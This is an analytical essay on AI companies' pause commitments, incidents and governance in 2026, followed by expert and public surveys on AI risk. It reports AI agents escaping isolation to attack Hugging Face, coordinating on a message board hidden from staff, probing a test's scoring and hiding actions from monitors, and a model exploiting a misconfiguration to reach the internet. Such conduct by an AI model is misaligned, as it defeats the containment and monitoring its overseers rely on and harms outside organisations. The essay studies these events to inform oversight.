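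OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal advisory group recommends what to require, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

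In 2023, Anthropic had taken the opposite view on a related point, writing that its model could count as less dangerous if society's defences improved, but not because other companies had released dangerous models. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each developer cites the others' carelessness to excuse its own.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update. Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also said it would publish safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks.

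Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, Anthropic now argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. The company's leaders now decide whether to pause. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

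Anthropic's argument has some force. If Anthropic stopped for a year and a less careful company overtook it, that company would control the most capable models. But every developer can say this about its competitors, and if they all do, none of them will stop, however bad the evidence becomes. Anthropic could also have made this argument in 2023, when it made the promise and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt similar policies. Regulation and similar promises from competitors would have made the promise easier to keep, but by 2026 Anthropic no longer expected enough of either.

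Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company and that he should hold it to that.

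Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. That conclusion seems too strong, because a company may follow a policy for years before abandoning it. But a promise the company can withdraw is least reliable when keeping it has become expensive, which is when a pause would matter most.

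Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for a company that is behind its competitors. They do let each company change its approach if it publicly explains why, as Anthropic did. Anthropic could also argue that it had merely reconsidered which risks were intolerable. If that argument is valid, the Seoul wording restricts companies very little.

### The attack on Hugging Face

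Between 11 and 13 July 2026, five months after version 3.0, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's framework had not prevented the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

The agents were in an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced their safeguards to measure the full risk. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well. The harm therefore came from an attempt to gather safety evidence. A conditional policy would require many more tests of this kind, so it would need rules for conducting them.

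Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff later said the agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' records was the most basic part of monitoring them.

METR investigated the attack and published its findings on 26 August. It found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently more to learn how the test's scoring worked than to steal the answers. OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports on the same day. Outsiders have examined this attack more thoroughly than any other 2026 event involving OpenAI. But they examined it after it had happened, whereas under a conditional policy they would have to judge whether it was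 safe to continue.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

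### What stopped, and for how long

The two companies announced or confirmed several pauses and delays in the months that followed. In each case, the company itself decided when it could safely continue.

| Case | What the company stopped | Condition for continuing | What the public could see | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | More secure research systems and wider monitoring | A company post describing the changes | Two weeks |
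| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment, with no stated amount | Company posts | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | A disclosure 22 days after training resumed | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not reported | Press reports about internal tests | Open-ended |
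| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Not reported | A company post | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, by December | Early training of new frontier models | Unrelated to any safety incident, according to Anthropic | A statement to the press | Six weeks |

OpenAI attributed its August pauses to the attack and to preliminary evidence about Astra, a model it had not yet released. In a 7 August statement quoted on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI treated this inconclusive evidence as a reason for stricter controls, much as a conditional policy would, and allowed affected work to continue only in environments that met a higher standard.

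The changes required more computing power and delayed projects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of that used by the models being monitored. Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every task in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Many other projects involving Astra stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

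The condition for restarting the largest run was vague. OpenAI said it would first train smaller models, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". It did not say how much evidence would be enough, or what result would keep the run on hold. *Path to Astra*, a later company post, gives 28 August as the restart date, ten days after the announcement. Readers could not have used the announcement to predict that date or to show that OpenAI had restarted too early.

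Fortune pointed out that without a full technical account of the attack, outsiders could hardly judge whether the new security measures were adequate. OpenAI published one on 26 August, two days before it restarted the run, which left little time for outsiders to comment. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, described the pressure to continue, telling reporters "There is an incredible feeling of urgency", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He mentioned the need to prepare for similar advances outside the company.

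On 1 September, OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level for hacking, and it began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model at that level if the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI also decides whether they are.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It used this access to reach a public chatbot while working on a training task, according to InfoCom. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training and testing its most capable models.

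The August post described controls designed so that a single breach would not let a model reach the internet. The September incident suggests that these controls either did not yet protect the whole system or did not work as intended. They had been in place for only a few weeks, and OpenAI had restarted its largest run 23 days before the incident. The incident shows that the company's confidence in August was a poor guide to whether its models could get out, though it does not prove that the restart was reckless, because OpenAI noticed the problem and stopped.

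OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards. To test them, it had groups of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. This was a better test than waiting for another accident, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked. It told the public that it had resumed on 23 October.

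Fixing the flaws that the agents found gives little evidence of how many they missed. OpenAI could have estimated the number missed by planting flaws, as researchers did in the blind audits, but The Straits Times does not mention an estimate of this kind.

A day before OpenAI's disclosure, METR and Redwood described several new weaknesses they had found in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs.

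Outsiders had found a way around the monitoring, one of OpenAI's three main safeguards. OpenAI may well have fixed everything, but training was under way before anyone independent had confirmed that the problem was gone. Aviation authorities, by contrast, checked the Boeing 737 MAX's redesigned software themselves before they let the plane carry passengers again.

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is probably the best example of a company acting on its own safety evidence, because the model had not caused a public accident and OpenAI gave up a product it had been ready to sell. But the decision applied only to release and did not establish whether OpenAI should keep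 developing the model or use it internally.

Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. In August, after its own incidents, it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Stopping the tests prevented more accidents like those it had disclosed in July, but also reduced the outside evidence available about the models. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic later delayed the early training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company said it made this decision independently of any safety incident, which would make the delay closer to a timed pause than to a policy conditional on evidence.

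### Reviews at each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI described how it now manages risk from research to public release. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, the company expected that requiring extra evidence during training would slow its releases but give it more confidence in proceeding. OpenAI had also concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it could not rely on isolation alone.

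During research, OpenAI contains its models, and frontier models no longer have access to the live internet while they train. Once a model passes into internal use, employees can give it access to much of the internet, the company's messages and its code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own alignment, which it tests, and on real-time monitoring. After release, it guards against misuse as well as misalignment. The review before internal use may therefore matter more than the one before public release, because internal use is when OpenAI relaxes containment, its strongest protection, and only its employees know about the decision.

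OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each research project to shut itself down. This would help most when somebody already knows something is wrong. The procedure OpenAI described in August aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff would then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they could not. An agent might therefore keep running for almost an hour before anyone gave the order to stop. Automatic pauses could eliminate most of that delay, whereas a faster control would save only seconds.

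### Outside evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal, promising evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

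OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies accepted independent assessments of their safety controls. The assessors can see some of the same models, code, training data and monitoring systems as OpenAI's researchers.

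METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can choose what to investigate within the agreed limits, but it had proposed a broader survey and wanted to study internal incidents. Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, will spend about six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027. Mowshowitz notes that Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds about models used only inside OpenAI. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work.

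These investigations by capable organisations are useful, but they do not amount to the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assignments were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR story, reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. So an engineer who knew that a training run had continued despite an alarm could not easily tell Apollo without her employer finding out.

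Apollo also cannot publish what it learned only from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That gives readers some protection, because a report full of refusals would make OpenAI look bad.

Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had accused them of sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over access that Altman had promised. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other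 employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

None of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of having evaluators inside a company. METR may discover that a model misbehaved during training, but it isn't assigned to find out whether managers ignored a rule that required them to stop. NPR mentions Anthropic's promise to set up such a programme but does not name any evaluators already working there. Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the industry's safety testing still takes place inside the companies.

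### Calls for a common rule

OpenAI's leaders now say they want limits that apply to everyone. In September, OpenAI said it would work towards international rules for deciding when development should slow or stop. In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki argued that developers should agree on how to measure progress and how much better their monitoring must become before they pass each threshold. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development, and within hours Altman and Greg Brockman published their proposal for limits on superintelligence.

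*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future by building it, and that they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. They also cited the September pause, which they said caused a real competitive disadvantage. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Altman and Brockman also wrote in their essay that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

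OpenAI's complaint closely matches the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its promise, as both say that caution puts them at a disadvantage. If they are right, a law that applied the same condition to everyone would reduce that disadvantage, while a voluntary policy will tend to weaken as competition increases. However, a company can easily say that it would accept a rule if everyone else did, and the companies could lobby for a weak one.

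### How to interpret the companies' record

The events of 2026 are some evidence that AI companies will stop work even when stopping sets them back. OpenAI interrupted valuable work in August and again in September, withheld a finished model, and devoted a lot of computing power to monitoring. No law required any of this. The company's safety policy is more than publicity, and it would be wrong to assume that companies will ignore every future warning.

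The same events could also be read less favourably, as companies choosing conditions they can meet and then deciding for themselves that they have met them. Anthropic removed a condition that might have stopped it for a long time. OpenAI restarted its largest run under a condition it never defined, and resumed training in October, three weeks before telling the public. The estimates of what the company lost by pausing are its own, and it benefits from appearing to have made a sacrifice.

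These interpretations are compatible, partly because the pauses were short. The longest stoppage with a stated duration was six weeks. A company can sincerely stop for eleven days to repair a fault that its engineers understand. A conditional policy might require it to stop for two years because researchers could not tell whether its next model was controllable, and nobody has seen whether a company would do that.

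There is also no good count of how often a company should have stopped and did not. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. If he is right, most of them led to no known pause. But OpenAI may have discovered many of them only later, in its review of past activity, and some may have been minor. An outside evaluator with access to the company's incident records could determine how many warranted a pause. METR asked to study internal incidents, but its current assignment does not include them.

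A conditional policy could keep much of what OpenAI did in September but change who made the final decision to resume training. OpenAI would still stop the training, search for weaknesses and repair them. Before it resumed, METR or a public regulator would have to confirm that the repairs worked, using a standard published before the pause. This might have extended the September pause by weeks, but the public would not have had to rely on the company's word that it was safe to continue.

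## What experts and the public say

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when it was safe to continue, but the *Statement on Superintelligence* would leave that decision to scientists and the public. Governments that adopted it would have to measure scientific consensus and public buy-in, probably with surveys. Researchers and pollsters have run many surveys on AI, and the results depend heavily on whom they asked and how they worded the questions.

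### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, an American research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the group analysed 1,580 of the replies.

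The most quoted question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the previous survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same question in that survey was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

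The low response rate makes it hard to know what the whole field thinks. In the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Among everyone invited, the share would be about 5 per cent if all those who didn't respond put the risk lower, and about 95 per cent if they all put it that high. Neither extreme is likely. In 2023, most groups of invited researchers responded at similar rates, but worried researchers may still have been keener to answer. The bias could also run the other way, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. The researchers who know the newest systems best work at the leading companies, which now publish less, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few of them.

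Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read one of the surveys and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked researchers to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its method is.

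O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked an open question instead. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey. About 7.6 per cent started it, and the final analysis covered 4,260 people. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 11 per cent named malicious use, the most common answer. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. About 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

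The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can believe AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity one day and still worry more about fraud this year. But a campaigner could quote either survey as the view of the scientific community, and leave a very different impression depending on which one they chose.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked them which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace. In October 2026, after the year's incidents, nearly 40 per cent of 103 researchers surveyed online by the news site Cybernews wanted development of the most advanced AI to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That sample is too small to show whether opinion has changed.

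### How widely the estimates vary

Researchers' estimates differ substantially, even though the median is 10 per cent. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a small summit on existential risk in February 2026, and a comment below it gives figures from an earlier forecasting tournament. In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and other experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

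| Who answered | What they estimated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 51% said 10% or more, and 26% said 25% or more |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, middle half 14% to 50%, full range 5% to 95% |
| Experts and expert forecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | About one in a million at the 5th percentile, 37% at the 95th |
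| 50 Nordic researchers and experts, November 2026 | Extinction or comparable loss of control before 2050 | From "low" to between 60% and 80% |

Even after leaving out the most extreme answers at both ends, the top of the tournament's range is about 400,000 times the bottom. Some of the variation comes from who took part. The summit's organisers warn that people who work on existential risk have usually already decided that it is serious. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent, about three times that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, though the question was worded slightly differently.

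People also understood the question differently, so two people could expect the same future and give very different estimates. One summit participant put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to reduce such confusion by asking a panel of experts for specific forecasts and then measuring their accuracy. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, it asked in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Deaths would be much easier to measure than disempowerment. The experts still disagree a great deal, even about harmless events. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium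 Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. The panel's record on questions like this will show who forecasts AI progress well, but those people may not be good at forecasting a catastrophe that has never happened.

Another approach is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see how the group answered, and can then revise their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round study of 272 experts. They judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so this does not show that they expected mass deaths. A council deciding whether to lift a prohibition could use the same method, which lets experts correct misunderstandings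 before anyone counts their answers.

### What the estimates do not measure

None of these results shows how many researchers think that alignment is solvable, or that anyone could verify that a superintelligence was safe. The probability of extinction is a poor substitute because it also depends on how likely anyone is to build superintelligence. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will build it, but is certain that it would kill everyone. Another is sure that someone will build it, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would kill everyone. Both would give AI Impacts an answer of 10 per cent, but they disagree strongly about whether a superintelligence would be safe.

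Many researchers doubt that today's methods will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67 per cent of the 475 people in an AAAI survey came from universities. O'Donovan and colleagues write that 76 per cent of respondents thought enlarging current systems was unlikely to produce AGI. Some low estimates of extinction risk may therefore reflect doubts about AI's abilities rather than confidence in its safety.

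The figures are easy to misquote for the same reason. Aaron Scher of MIRI, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), described the median view as about a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone if people keep building it. The survey question did not include the condition "if people keep building it", and it covered disempowerment as well as death.

### Whether researchers think safety is achievable

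Individual researchers have expressed views that the surveys don't cover. Roman Yampolskiy, among the most pessimistic, argues that even if an advanced system were safe, nobody could prove it. He would presumably never vote to lift a prohibition if doing so required proof of safety.

MIRI's position is also bleak, but it depends on the state of the science. Scher told TVW that building superintelligence with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, makes the same claim about present methods, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). They argue in part that developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, so engineers cannot inspect what a system plans to do. A much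 better science of alignment could therefore change MIRI's position, though it might not change Yampolskiy's.

Yoshua Bengio treats safe superintelligence as a research goal. He said in Hardin's press release that before advancing towards it, scientists must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or misuse. Taken literally, this is stricter than the standard for drugs or aircraft. Stuart Russell has long argued that AI could be safe if developers built it to be uncertain about what people want, so that it would have a reason to accept correction. He objects that companies are continuing without meeting any adequate standard. Geoffrey Hinton says that nobody knows whether people can coexist with superintelligent AI. He called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added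 that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will control so much of the information people receive. He might therefore oppose a conditional policy even if its condition were easy to meet, since someone would need the power to decide which systems could exist.

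Researchers who have worked at the leading laboratories are often more worried than the median AI Impacts survey respondent. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

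A researcher can give a high estimate without thinking the problem is insoluble. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he considers absurdly high, but he says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced it. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed him, Irving and 10 other current and former laboratory employees. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

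### Turning opinions into a rule

A government could try to settle whether a particular AI system is safe by polling experts. Suppose it asks 30 AI safety specialists and 70 other AI researchers whether the system is safe and whether the risk of a catastrophe is below 1 per cent. Of the safety specialists, 12 call it safe and three put the risk below 1 per cent. Of the others, 65 call it safe and 42 put the risk below 1 per cent. Some people say yes only to the first question because they consider a risk of, say, 3 per cent safe enough.

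The government must also choose how many have to agree. The table shows whether the answers would meet a majority requirement and a 90 per cent requirement.

| Who counts as an expert | "The system is safe" | "The risk is below 1 per cent" |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77% agree: passes with a majority rule, fails at 90% | 45% agree: fails both |
| Only the 70 other AI researchers | 93% agree: passes both | 60% agree: passes with a majority rule, fails at 90% |
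| Only the 30 safety specialists | 40% agree: fails both | 10% agree: fails both |

With the same expert answers, the system passes under four of the 12 possible rules. An official who knew roughly what the experts thought could get either result by choosing the rule. Governments would therefore need to agree on the rule before anyone had a system to approve.

There is no neutral way to choose the experts. Safety specialists know most about how AI can fail, but many entered the field because they were already worried about AI. Other AI researchers may know less about the risks, and their careers may depend on continued development. One critic of the summit survey estimated that its participants represented only about 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, so even a panel of safety specialists could leave out many of the field's views.

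The rule would also have to specify how to count people who don't know. One group in the Nordic survey thought there was far too little knowledge to give an estimate. If 60 members of a 100-person panel say a system is safe, five say it is not and 35 are unsure, 92 per cent of those with an opinion consider it safe, but only 60 per cent of the whole panel does. If the burden of proof is on the developer, people who are unsure should count as not yet convinced.

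Small differences in wording can also change survey answers. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they expected an even chance by 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap between two such similar-sounding questions. A panel's answers about "safe" and "controllable" systems could be just as sensitive to wording.

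The 2024 survey results would narrowly fail a rule that permitted frontier development only if most researchers put the risk of extinction or disempowerment below 10 per cent. They would fall far short if the rule required 90 per cent of researchers to do so. A government could not settle the matter by also consulting AI systems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question, and their answer of 10 per cent matched the researchers' latest median. But models learn from what people write, probably including articles about these surveys, so this is not independent agreement.

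### How climate scientists report agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, has long experience of stating what scientists agree on. Its authors review the published research rather than polling scientists. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use phrases with fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means at least 66 per cent, and "exceptionally unlikely" means no more than 1 per cent.

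Rating evidence separately from agreement, as IPCC reports do, would be very useful for AI. After a few weeks of testing, a panel might agree almost unanimously that a system was safe. A survey would record a strong consensus, but an IPCC-style report would also record that the evidence was limited. On superintelligence today, such a report would probably record limited evidence and low agreement.

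A treaty could require the assessors to have high confidence that a catastrophe was exceptionally unlikely. This would be much clearer than "broad scientific consensus", but would still allow a risk of up to 1 per cent. An annual risk of 1 per cent would be a million times the looser end of Russell's range.

The IPCC also took a long time to reach firm conclusions. In 1995 it wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and only in 2021 did it call human influence on warming "unequivocal". Throughout that period, scientists were studying the same planet with shared data. AI companies replace their models within months and hold much of the evidence themselves, so an assessment could be out of date before it was finished. The prohibition in the Statement would at least give assessors more time.

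### Polls of the public

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, shortly before it published the Statement. The Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The Institute's summary gives no response rate.

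The 64 per cent combines support for a conditional policy with support for a permanent ban. The Institute separates the two for "expert-level" AI, with 40 per cent wanting development to wait for proof of safety and control and 17 per cent wanting it never to happen. Just under 10 per cent chose one of the other two options, development through normal business processes or development as quickly as possible, according to the full report by the Future of Life Institute (2025). That leaves about a third who chose none of the four answers.

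The press release for the Statement does not mention that the 64 per cent includes people who would never allow superintelligence. In it, Max Tegmark says that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure that apparently counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including the undecided. The Institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it published these figures, so polls by independent bodies are a useful check.

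*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a poll by Yahoo News and YouGov. *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (Komsomolskaya Pravda) reports an online survey that the polling company Russian Field ran in Russia with the website Naked Science. O'Donovan and colleagues quote a British survey by the Office for National Statistics.

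| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, US adults, published October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 US adults, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Russian Field, 1,800 Russian adults, November 2026 | Are fears of AI escaping human control justified or exaggerated? | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated, 10% unsure |
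| Office for National Statistics, UK adults, 2023 | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 28% yes, 57% no or balanced |

These polls support the Institute's finding that many people are worried, but none included a question about a prohibition. AP-NORC's 64 per cent matches the Institute's figure only by coincidence, because a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The AP-NORC poll is closer to the Statement on one point, since about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

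Wording affects the public's answers as much as the experts'. In March 2025, 37 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race. Seven months later, 53 per cent told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Opinion may have changed, but it would be odd for more people to think this likely than to be concerned about it. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares earlier polls that differ in the same way. In one survey, about half of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 19 per cent were uncertain. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72 per cent preferred to slow AI development.

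People are also more likely to support safety measures when a question mentions no drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found 86 per cent support for a guaranteed off switch. Few people would object to an off switch in itself, but some might if they learned that it would delay a medical treatment.

### What would count as public buy-in

People who oppose superintelligence today might not object if it were safe. In the Institute's poll, only 17 per cent said that developers should never build expert-level AI. Support could reach 83 per cent if scientists showed that it was safe and all the other respondents accepted it. To test public buy-in, pollsters would have to ask people whether they would want superintelligence even if it were safe, and describe how it might affect their jobs and their influence over government.

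The Statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in, may also be less independent than they look. Respondents to the Institute's poll ranked international scientific organisations first when asked who should determine the course of advanced AI. If those organisations announced a consensus that a system was safe, many people would probably believe them, so public buy-in would add little protection if the scientists were wrong.

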